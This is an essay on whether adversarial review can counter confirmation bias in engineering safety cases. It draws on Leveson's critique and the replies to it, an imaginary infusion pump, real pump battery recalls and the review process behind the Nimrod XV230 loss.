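# Adversarial review of safety cases as a remedy for confirmation bias

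## Safety cases, confirmation bias and what a reviewer can challenge

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or reliability. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The method has since spread to aerospace, railways, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and more recently to companies that develop advanced AI.

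Whoever writes a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a systems-safety researcher, argues that this leads them to collect evidence of safety when they should be looking for hazards. Psychologists call the general tendency confirmation bias. One proposed remedy is adversarial review, in which reviewers look for reasons why the safety argument fails. Its usefulness depends heavily on whether reviewers can examine the system itself or only the document.

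### The parts of a safety case

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defined a safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably" safe in a particular context of use. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The context matters because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting; Kelly's example is a house brick. Regulators used to rely mainly on prescriptive codes, and an operator who met the code could claim to be safe. After disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform, new standards required operators to supply the safety argument themselves.

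The developer or operator normally writes the safety case. Its readers include regulators, customers, firms that build the system into something larger, and the people who will run the system. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists decisions that the case should inform: whether to accept the basic concept, whether to deploy, whether to change the system or gather more evidence, and when to retire it.

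Infusion pumps, which push drugs and other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, give a concrete instance. In FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case when they seek clearance for a new or modified pump. FDA staff then decide whether the pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Suppose a manufacturer writes this much-reduced case for an imaginary battery-powered pump:

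- Main claim: the pump is acceptably safe for giving drugs to adults on a hospital ward, including up to four hours on battery while staff move a patient.
- Argument: the hazard analysis lists the ways the pump could harm a patient, and the two sub-claims deal with the most serious of them, a wrong dose and a loss of power without warning.
- Sub-claim 1: the pump delivers within 5 percent of the programmed dose. Evidence: flow measurements on 30 pumps.
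- Sub-claim 2: the pump sounds an alarm at least 30 minutes before its battery runs out. Evidence: discharge tests on 20 batteries, and a certificate that the programmers followed a coding standard.

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and engineers perform it on the system, not on the safety argument. The line in the argument that mentions this analysis connects a battery test to the safety of a patient, but in real cases it is often missing. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, found that some supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables without explaining how these related to safety. Kelly adds that it is possible to have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

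### Confirmation bias and advocacy

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experimental literature, Nickerson (1998) uses the term to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, expectations or a current hypothesis. A person can do either without doing the other.

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic experiment on how people seek evidence. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and was told whether each set fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "consecutive even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that the set fits, as will happen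 with every other set that matches this hypothesis. The student can discover the error only by trying a set that breaks the hypothesis but fits the rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of eight sets before their first announcement, while the 22 who announced wrong rules had tried an average of fewer than four. Fifteen of those 22 never tried a set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down.

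Another psychologist, Wetherick, objected in 1962 that a set of numbers does not show why someone chose it. A student who offers 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "goes up by two" or to eliminate "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood falsification but many did not. Wetherick's objection applies well to safety cases, because the record of a passed test does not show whether the engineer was trying to make the pump fail.

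People can misinterpret evidence even when nobody has selected it to support a conclusion. Nickerson describes a study in which Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed the child came from a high socioeconomic background rated the performance above grade level, while the group that believed the child came from a low one rated it below.

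In the imaginary pump example, an engineer who tests only new batteries because they seem the natural thing to test has made a biased search. A colleague who reads a hospital's report of a pump that died early, and attributes the failure to a nurse forgetting the charger, may be interpreting the report in a biased way. A manager who knows that old batteries fail, and leaves the result out because the launch is in March, is engaging in deliberate advocacy under commercial pressure. Nickerson distinguishes this from confirmation bias because attorneys and debaters build one-sided cases knowingly, whereas the bias is mostly unwitting, but grants that the line is hard to draw in practice. SCSC also attributes deliberate omission to a completely different human trait.

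The difference affects the choice of remedy. Wason's students had no stake in a wrong rule, so relieving them of commercial pressure would not have helped, but someone suggesting 1, 2, 3 would have. Such suggestions would do little to uncover a test result hidden in a company's files; for that, a reviewer needs access to the raw records. There is some encouraging evidence on unwitting bias. In studies that Nickerson cites, people who had not volunteered reasons against their own view could produce them when explicitly asked. Nickerson also concludes that once people have taken a position, defending it tends to become their main purpose, which suggests that a challenge does more good before the author has committed to a conclusion.

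SCSC blames part of the problem on the usual definitions of an assurance case, under which the author's task is to demonstrate that the system is safe. SCSC considers a well-made case a success even if it fails to establish its main claim, because people learn from it that the system is not ready.

### Kelly's steps for reviewing an argument

Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language. Claims (goals) branch downward through explanations of the reasoning (strategies) to evidence (solutions). SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a staged review procedure derived from a 2007 paper by Kelly. The steps run from easy to hard, and a reviewer who cannot complete one may have little reason to continue.

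The reviewer first identifies the argument's claims and assumptions, and which evidence supports which claim. SCSC notes that this too often takes "industrial archaeology", and that whole rounds of review comments are then about presentation. Next, the reviewer checks the argument's form for faults such as circular reasoning and unsupported claims. Software can do some of this checking. The reviewer then asks whether the author has spelled out enough for anyone to judge the reasoning. In the pump case, "runs out" needs a definition, because a battery with a little charge left may be too weak to drive the motor.

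The fourth step, criticism and defeat, takes the most knowledge. The reasoning in a safety case is generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain, and the reviewer has to judge whether the premises together are strong enough. A defeater is any specific reason for doubt, whether it contradicts a claim or undermines the inference from evidence to claim. SCSC names six attributes to examine, and a careful reader with the pump's documents could find fault under each.

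| Attribute | An objection to the pump's case |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The hazard analysis also lists air in the infusion line, and no sub-claim deals with it. |
| Dependency | The alarm setting and the discharge tests rest on the same model of the battery, so one error would spoil both. |
| Definition | The claim covers hospital wards, and the buyer plans to use the pump in ambulances. |
| Directness | A certificate about coding practice is only indirect evidence that the alarm sounds. |
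| Relevance | The engineers tested software version 1.0, and the pump on sale runs version 1.1. |
| Robustness | The alarm came 31 minutes before the battery ran out, one minute better than the claim requires. |

SCSC adds an audit of the evidence. The reviewer checks that the test reports exist, that competent people produced them, and that the reports support the author's conclusions. If the author claims that the team has closed every hazard in the log, the reviewer should check this against the log.

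None of this strictly requires an outsider. SCSC also recommends self-review, either by colleagues who have kept some independence or by people who can imagine being responsible for acceptance and ask what they would find unconvincing. It says that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

### Reading the argument and examining the system

Every objection in the table starts from something in the paperwork. Suppose the pump's batteries weaken after two years on a ward, and the alarm then sounds only eight minutes before they run out. A good reader may well ask how old the tested batteries were, but somebody would have to run an old pump until its battery is empty to find the eight-minute figure.

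A hazard that nobody listed is harder still, and there was a real example in 2026. According to AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026), Ivenix pumps running software version 5.10.1 or earlier could misstate their remaining battery capacity after long use on battery, and might then shut down without the standard low-battery alarms. Sub-claim 2 addresses exactly this failure. The remedy for hospitals was to install version 5.10.2, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps*.

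Version 5.10.2 had a battery fault of its own. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump could report a false battery health value, typically 69 percent, and set off a depletion alarm that shuts it down within five minutes unless someone connects it to mains power. As of April 30 the manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, had reported no serious injuries or deaths from the problem.

Now put that fault into the imaginary pump. Sub-claim 2 promises an alarm at least 30 minutes before the battery runs out. The battery has not run out. The sub-claim is still true and the discharge tests are still valid, yet the infusion stops, and what stops it is the alarm that the author offered as protection. A reader going through the six attributes would have no particular reason to stumble on this. Engineers who ran the new software for long enough, or who worked out what the pump does when its battery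 reading is wrong, might have found it. (FDA's notice does not discuss Fresenius Kabi's safety case or any review of it, so the episode is no evidence about the quality of either.)

The boundary between reading and examining is blurry. FDA's 2014 guidance contains tables of pump hazards, including false alarms caused by a faulty sensor or a wrong threshold. A reader who compared those tables with the imaginary pump's hazard analysis could spot the gap without examining a pump, because the tables draw on what people learned from other pumps. But FDA tells manufacturers that the tables are examples and that each design needs its own analysis.

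FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. The reviewer can then question more, such as who took part in the analysis and which techniques they used, but the argument cannot list what they missed. FDA's reviewers therefore look outside the document and use data from pumps already on the market to check whether the arguments hold. SCSC acknowledges that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field even to recognise that something is absent.

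### Corrective and defensive effects

Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in rubber-stamping, and they want risk management to underpin the argument. Reviews raise a similar worry, because a review can change much of the document without changing the system it describes. The following test applies to every case discussed from here on. A review has a corrective effect if it changes the hazard list, the design, the scope of the claim or the decision. It has a defensive effect if it changes only the wording, the record of answered objections or the authors' confidence. These are working definitions for comparing cases, not established terms in safety engineering.

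Suppose a reviewer of the imaginary pump objects that the manufacturer tested only new batteries. The effect is corrective if the engineers test old ones, discover the eight-minute warning and make the alarm sound earlier. It is also corrective if they leave the pump alone but narrow the claim to batteries less than a year old and require hospitals to replace them on time. The effect is defensive if they instead write a paragraph, however good, on why new batteries are representative, and someone marks the objection closed.

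This test can mislead, and it is sometimes hard to apply. The engineers might try old batteries and find nothing wrong. The effect then counts as defensive because only their confidence has changed, even though that confidence now rests on a measurement it lacked before. A defensive effect therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer wasted anyone's time. It can also be hard to tell whether a review caused a change that followed it, because design teams change things for their own reasons. And a corrective effect may not be an improvement. Hospitals installed version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix software to remove one battery fault, but the new version had a different one.

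## Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Leveson, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began studying safety cases in depth after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, while advising the presidential commission on the oil spill. Many people were suggesting that safety cases would solve the American offshore industry's troubles, but she came out against requiring them in the United States. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. Many engineers would also use the term for a report that simply records what engineers did while following a prescribed process. Some of the later disagreement stems from this difference in definition.

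### The argument step by step

Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about the same time, gives the reasoning in a very short form:

1. It is always possible to produce evidence that a system is safe, and an argument to go with it, whether or not the system is safe.
2. People focus on evidence, and interpret it, in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves.
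3. People whose goal is to prove that a system is safe will therefore focus on the evidence that it is.
4. So an argument for safety should not be the basis for certifying a system.

The imaginary infusion pump supports the claim that such evidence is always available. The manufacturer could have collected the same good results with new batteries even if the pump's alarm came far too late with old ones. A regulator needs to know how often an unsafe system comes with an equally good case. If 95 of every 100 safe pumps came with a convincing safety case, and so did 90 of every 100 unsafe ones, the regulator would learn almost nothing from a convincing case about whether a pump was safe.

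The four steps leave out the reader of the case, and a sceptical reader might catch what the author missed. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, an email thread named after a newspaper article, addressed this by adding that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. "Without some way of combating confirmation bias", she concluded, safety cases would be less effective than prescriptive regulation, in which the rules specify design features or the steps that developers must follow. Her objection leaves room for adversarial review, which is meant to combat that bias.

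### Required hazard analysis as the alternative

Leveson's model of good practice is MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety. Developers who follow it must identify, track, and eliminate or control hazards from early design through to operation. They also write a safety plan, which the customer approves. They cannot choose what kind of argument to make for certification.

The reports this process produces also make a more modest claim. Squair (2013), an Australian engineer, described a few by American contractors in *Measurement + Control*, an earlier thread on the same mailing list. They invariably stated something like "all hazards identified in this report have been eliminated or controlled", and did not call the system safe. Squair saw some wisdom in this wording, because it at least reminds readers that there may be hazards nobody identified.

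Leveson recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method she helped to create, for the analysis itself. Analysts using traditional methods mostly look for parts that could fail. An STPA analyst starts from a model of who or what controls the system, works out which constraints on the system's behavior would prevent an accident, and then looks for ways a controller could violate them. In the pump, the software is a controller because it reads the battery's condition and can shut the pump down. Shutting down is dangerous while a patient needs the drug, so the analyst looks for what could make the software do it at the wrong time. One possible cause is a false battery reading, a fault that Fresenius Kabi's pumps turned out to have in 2026.

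Leveson's remedy, STPA, relies on the same psychology as her objection. STPA analysts set out to find scenarios that end in harm. If she is right that people see what their goal leads them to look for, this goal should make them better at finding problems.

She supports it with an example from missile defense. A team made what she calls a non-advocate assessment of a new US ballistic missile defense system, looking for ways it might launch a missile inadvertently. The team found so many that deployment and testing had to wait six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the cause was a situation the software did not cover or an obscure timing problem between components. According to Leveson, neither fault trees, which trace an accident back to component failures, nor other standard techniques could have found these scenarios.

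The assessment had a corrective effect, since it lengthened the hazard list and delayed the deployment. It is weaker as evidence against safety cases, because the assessors were independent and also used a new technique, so nobody can say which of the two made the difference. A second comparison in Leveson's slides suggests that the technique matters by itself. Researchers from MIT and JAXA, the Japanese space agency, applied STPA and fault trees to an unmanned cargo spacecraft, and every cause they list was found either by both methods or by STPA alone. Neither example included a safety case for the same system, so neither shows what a safety case would have missed. The results also come from a creator of STPA.

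Leveson and Thomas (2023) returned to the subject in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, which does not mention confirmation bias and focuses on timing. They argue that an argument cannot make a system safe after engineers have built it. By then the important decisions are expensive to reverse, so developers have a strong incentive to find a minor patch that they can argue is "safe enough". They add that many, if not most, software-related accidents happen when the software does exactly what its specification requires, because the specification was wrong. Confirming that such software meets its requirements would therefore not show that it is safe.

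### The mailing-list dispute of 2014

The most detailed replies to Leveson are on the System Safety Mailing List, where engineers and academics argued with her in early 2014. The thread began with an opinion piece by the chair of the US Chemical Safety Board and soon turned to whether safety cases work.

Les Chambers, an engineer, had written the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground rail network in Asia, a three-year project with 50 people. It set out what the safety plan had promised, what the team did, and the evidence that they had done it. At the end Chambers also checked that the team had dealt with every entry in the hazard log. Leveson answered that a final report of this kind was not what she meant by a safety case.

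Chambers's more general point is harder to set aside. Under any regime, a developer gives a regulator statements and evidence, and can be selective with facts. A prescribed test may produce excellent paperwork whether or not anyone learned anything from it. Chambers asked for a real case in which prescriptive regulation had reduced the bias. Leveson replied that a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias", because people just follow it and do not select what to show the regulator. She gave no example, and said that she had run out of time and tolerance for email discussions.

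Whether she is right depends on how much a rule leaves to the engineers' judgment. Suppose a rule tells the pump's manufacturer to discharge ten batteries that have spent two years in use. The engineers will find the late alarm whatever they hoped to find. If the rule only tells them to identify the pump's hazards, they still have to judge which scenarios are credible, and their hopes can affect each of those judgments. MIL-STD-882 also leaves a good deal to judgment. By Leveson's own description, it states what developers must do but not how, and a particular program may or may not require each of its tasks.

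Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld objected to Leveson's use of the term "confirmation bias". He reserved it for cases in which a person believes something, acts as if it were true, experiences the world accordingly, and ends up believing it more firmly for no other reason. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, answered that psychologists do not define it this way, and Nickerson's review of the literature supports her. The choice of term matters little, because Ladkin accepted that people may believe a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it, and that this would be a bias worth naming.

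Ladkin's better argument, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), was that assessors face documents full of arguments and evidence, and probably a couple of the people who wrote them, whether or not anyone calls the documents a safety case. He said he knew of companies that presented the same material for the same equipment in civil aerospace certification and in safety-case proceedings. If so, any bias in the material is the same under both regimes.

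Ladkin also said he had seen no systematic bias among the six to twelve professional assessors he worked with, or among the many students he had taught to assess arguments. This is weak evidence, since the bias is mostly unwitting and he made no comparison that would reveal it. He did see assessors come under pressure when a standard was vague. One standard for electronic safety systems allows developers to reuse old software if they have "adequate documentation" of its record. Few developers know what that means, and they are outraged when they find out, so assessors feel pressure to accept less. Ladkin's solution was to spell out what counts as adequate evidence, which is a step toward the prescription Leveson wanted.

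He also asked why the engineers who check designs in American civil aviation don't suffer badly from confirmation bias, if it is such a big problem. Leveson had cited civil aviation as an industry with an excellent record, prescriptive rules and no safety cases. Tom Ferrell (2014), of an aviation consultancy, attributed the low level of bias to the way the reviews work. Several specialists from industry and government check each other's work and ask a lot of what-if questions, and at least one party is supposed to be free of the project's cost and schedule pressures. Ferrell thought the system broke down when political pressure interfered or when reviewers started checking the format of the data instead of its content, and he expected the same problems under safety cases. His account is one practitioner's opinion, but if he is right, independent challenge explains some of the success that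 Leveson credits to prescription.

The most useful counterexample came from Tracy White (2014), who set out to write a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An inquiry into a rail accident at Waterfall had recommended the device, so White began with the impression that it made the train safer. The evidence indicated that fitting the release increased the risk and that removing or disabling it would reduce the risk overall, so White could not make the planned claim. No adversary was involved, so an author's initial goal does not always decide the result. White does not report what the railway then did about the doors, and an author who had missed the same problem would not have known to report it.

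White accepted that a safety case author can ignore bad results, but said a test engineer working under prescriptive rules can too, and called it dishonesty in both cases. The reply is fair, but it doesn't cover the engineer who explains a bad result away and believes the explanation.

Squair (2014) had changed his mind about safety cases more than once and came to oppose them. He thought the word "safety" in the name reflected their role as advocacy, and he doubted that drawing the argument as a diagram would help, since experiments had shown that people overlook what a fault tree leaves out. But he said he would have more faith in safety cases if they always had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and still more if authors had to argue that their system was unsafe. He wanted people to treat the claim of safety as a scientific hypothesis and challenge it with an independent method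 and independent evidence before accepting it.

Andrew Rae of the University of York, who described himself as on the other side of the debate from Leveson, had already argued in December 2013 for an outside person or body with a somewhat adversarial mindset. He considered this the only real way to distinguish managing safety well from merely thinking one does. Rae (2014) later tried to list what the two sides still disagreed about. Nobody thought a safety case could replace competent review. Rae held that every kind of safety assurance needs strong review, and understood Leveson to believe that strict rules reduce the effort it takes. He found one scientific disagreement, over whether writing out an explicit argument makes confirmation bias worse. Rae thought stating one's reasons openly would help combat it.

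### Replies from regulators, researchers and practitioners

Wilkinson responded as a regulator in a review with the same title as Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He had regulated the North Sea oil industry for ten years, where he worked on developing the UK's safety case regime, and had then been the main architect of Australia's offshore safety authority. He agreed that Leveson made important points about confirmation bias. He wrote that this was why the UK and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator, a role he thought her paper neglected.

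Wilkinson also argued that prescriptive rules have the same problem of evidence. They rest on an unstated claim that whoever follows them will be safe, which is no easier to prove than a safety case. He doubted that rules could have kept up with the industry's technology at all. Leveson often praises the US Navy's submarine safety program, but Wilkinson replied that a single organization runs that fleet and it has only a few classes of vessel, whereas many companies operate offshore platforms and nearly every platform is different.

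His reply shows that Leveson was attacking something narrower than the regimes he had worked in, where the author's argument was never meant to be enough for approval. But he does not answer her claim that reviewers share the authors' bias, and he gives no example of a regulator's challenge revealing a hazard. He also had an interest in defending these regimes, because he had built two of them.

A more searching reply came from the University of York, where much of the safety case method originated. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject criticisms that assume developers produce safety cases only at the end of a project. The method's inventors had said from the start that the case should grow along with the design. But *Safety Cases* calls the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism that deserves consideration.

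Leveson is right that safety cases are often written late, although the York researchers are also right that the method does not call for this. Rae, a supporter of safety cases, wished there were fewer examples of people writing them in retrospect, and admitted that calling these improper became less convincing with each one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still lists after-the-fact assurance among the failings of current practice. It also links the timing to confirmation bias, because there is more pressure to show that a system is safe once it is finished.

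Habli and colleagues then ask whether safety cases work, and find the evidence poor. The main earlier study relied on a literature review and on what people said in interviews, and reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". They think the community risks a crisis of legitimacy if it can't do better. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, no firm will build the same system twice to compare two methods, and accidents are too rare to serve as a measure. But most other safety activities lack good evidence too. Habli and colleagues want to know whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how. They propose writing down rival accounts of what a safety case does to an engineering project, including some quite negative ones, and running studies to see which fits best.

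Evidence on what practitioners think is limited. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people, including developers, safety analysts and two assessors from a US certifying agency. Some worried that the method was too flexible, because a manufacturer could overlook or omit some aspect of safety. The researchers interpret this as a worry about confirmation bias, conflicts of interest, or both. When participants rated seven kinds of challenge by importance, this one came sixth, and the difficulty of navigating a very large safety case came first. Seven of the nine recommended a stronger analysis process involving more people, including outside reviewers, and seven recommended starting early.

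One analyst in the study described the opposite of what Leveson fears. Writing the argument down had made the analyst notice assumptions and ask whether any evidence supported them. Nine volunteers cannot show how common either experience is, and people cannot reliably report a bias they don't know they have.

Hobbs (2015) goes much further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have demonstrated that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case untainted by the bias. Less than two years earlier, Ladkin had looked for studies of how the bias affects people assessing arguments and found only one, which supported his view that the effect was small. The psychology makes it very likely that some bias gets into safety cases, but nobody in this dispute had measured how much gets in, or how much more than into other kinds of assurance.

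### Whether safety cases are worse or only not immune

Leveson argues persuasively, in four steps, that a favorable argument from someone who wanted to make it deserves little weight until somebody has tried to refute it. But to show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives, she would also need to show that unsafe systems get through prescriptive regulation less often. In the numerical example above, 90 of every 100 unsafe pumps came with a convincing case. The number that would satisfy a prescribed process might be 50 or 95. No one has either figure for any real industry.

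Accident records cannot easily supply the missing evidence. Leveson notes that civil aviation and the submarine program have excellent records without safety cases, but in the same thread she called it "dicey at best" to link different countries' accident rates to how they regulate. Her warning also applies to her own examples, because industries differ in technology, culture and how well they review their own work.

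There is still some reason to suspect that safety cases are more exposed to bias, because the more a developer can choose which evidence to present and how to argue from it, the more opportunities bias has to affect the result. Leveson reported that companies in industries with a poor safety culture were promoting safety cases in the United States because they hoped to escape the hazard analysis that existing standards require. If they succeeded, that analysis would be lost whether or not the people writing the safety cases were biased.

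However, an explicit argument gives a critic something to attack, whereas a certificate of compliance may rest on an unwritten assumption, for example that the rule suits this particular system. White made this point with a saying attributed to Kelly, that evidence without an argument is unexplained. Both effects could well be present at once, and we can't tell by reasoning alone which is larger.

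Rae suggested experiments that might help resolve the dispute. Researchers could test whether setting out the argument helps or hinders reviewers in finding its weaknesses, which kinds of error reviewers are good at spotting, and how much worse they do when led to expect a safe system. He also recommended that the opponents design an experiment together, as researchers in another field had done to settle a dispute about goal setting.

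### What adversarial review would leave unsolved

Adversarial review targets the bias itself by giving someone the goal of finding fault. On Leveson's own premise, this should change which evidence that person notices. In the numerical example, adversarial review is worth having if it stops many of the 90 unsafe pumps and few of the 95 safe ones. It also answers part of her claim that reviewers share the authors' bias, because that claim is strongest when reviewers have no task except to follow the argument. Experiments are needed to establish whether people who are told to doubt really do so.

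Adversarial review would answer Leveson's worry about missing hazards only if the reviewers analyzed the system themselves, as the missile defense assessors did. Even then, her complaint about timing would stand. Reviewers who start when the safety case is complete arrive even later than its author, when the design is finished and a launch date may be close. The missile defense example shows that a late challenge can still succeed, though it caused a six-month delay, and Leveson reports that people have since used the analysis earlier, as they make changes to the system. Reviewers could also begin during design, but someone would have to give them access at that stage, and making the review adversarial does not ensure that.

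Adversarial review also wouldn't ease the shortage of competent regulators, and could make it worse. The Safety of Work, a podcast, explains safety cases as a response to regulators' limited knowledge, resources and access, because the company has to convince the regulator. But the regulator still has to judge whether the company has succeeded, and attacking an argument takes at least as much expertise as following it. According to Leveson's figures from 2014, Norway had about 100 people, all with postgraduate or equivalent training, to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or roughly 58 installations each. If a serious review took one person a month, an American inspector would need almost five years to review each installation once.

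Leveson adds that good experts may not want to work for government wages, and that companies keep many design details secret, which rules out independent evaluation by the public. She also recalls a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted the companies' calculations of accident probability. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer, and telling him to be more adversarial would not have given him one.

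## The Nimrod safety case and its independent adviser

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, had endorsed the manufacturer's share of the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

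The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out what had gone wrong, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Sceptics of safety cases often cite the accident, as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes, and Leveson is one of them. Nobody had the job of attacking the Nimrod's safety argument, so the accident can't show whether adversarial review works. But Haddon-Cave recorded in unusual detail what the reviewers did, and enough is known about the aircraft to work out what they missed.

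### How the fire started

XV230 refuelled from a tanker and turned towards its operational area. Eleven minutes after refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew declared a Mayday and began descending towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and a Harrier pilot above reported that XV230 had exploded.

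An RAF Board of Inquiry had already found that a hot-air duct in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage, had probably ignited the fuel. Haddon-Cave agreed, and concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The next most likely source of the fuel was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes.

The danger had built up in three stages. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air for starting the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace, the forerunner of BAE Systems, added an air-conditioning unit that drew its air from the duct, so the duct stayed hot in flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, and fuel could now overflow from a valve just forward of the compartment.

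Haddon-Cave later called the loss a pure technical failure. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes it as an accident with no technical failure, because on the most likely account the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the RAF had maintained and flown the aircraft correctly. The two descriptions can be reconciled because the fault was in the design. A reviewer who checked each part for defects could therefore have passed both the valve and the duct. Leveson says traditional hazard analysis tends to miss this kind of accident.

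### How the safety case was produced

New regulations in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on one for the Nimrod had already begun, but the fleet had been flying for over 30 years, so it was written long after the aircraft was designed.

According to the Review, in a passage quoted by Pennington in *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer did not work on it for all of that time, because the MOD carried out the last phase itself. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) dated the outsourcing of the safety case to 2004–05. That conflicts with the Review's dates and with his statement in the same speech that the manufacturer took four years over it.

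BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case for the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft's support. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes BAE's work as badly planned and rushed. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" (not shown to be under control) and 30 percent "Unclassified" (not given a risk category). Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct and the air-conditioning unit. For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work.

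BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. In the 2017 speech he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team could have found the gap itself. It had delegated management of the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. It signed off the work although, according to the executive summary, it had failed to read BAE's reports carefully or check them in any other way. In the third phase the team had to decide whether the outstanding risks were acceptable, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable".

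In November 2004 the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case still had about four months to run, but the MOD did not consider what the incident meant for the fleet or the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

### What QinetiQ was supposed to do

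The project team should have appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that it never properly did so, and that it also failed to follow its own safety management plan. QinetiQ instead had the similar title of "independent advisor", but no one had settled what that role involved, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for never clarifying it.

An MOD contract for another project, published on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder, specifies the independent safety auditor's role in detail. The auditor must get a plan accepted within four weeks, then check the safety work for correctness, completeness and validity, attend the project's safety meetings, and supply audit reports to its safety committee. An auditor who did not read the documents would clearly breach such a contract.

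QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and its people asked no intelligent questions there. It did not check that BAE had assessed the risks appropriately or had included evidence that the precautions existed. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, in breach of the relevant regulations and standards. The executive summary calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

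BAE's concealment is only a partial excuse, because anyone who read the reports could have counted the hazards they left open. Each organisation could assume that another had done the checking, which probably did more harm than the concealment. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team "outsourced its thinking", and an independent adviser's signature makes this easy. QinetiQ's endorsement raised confidence in the safety case without adding to what anyone knew about the aircraft.

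QinetiQ was independent in the sense that it had neither designed the Nimrod nor written the safety case. BAE, by contrast, was assessing modifications that its own predecessor had made, which was a good reason to want an outside reviewer. But neither QinetiQ's independence nor its unclear role gave it any particular reason to look for problems.

### The responses to the Review

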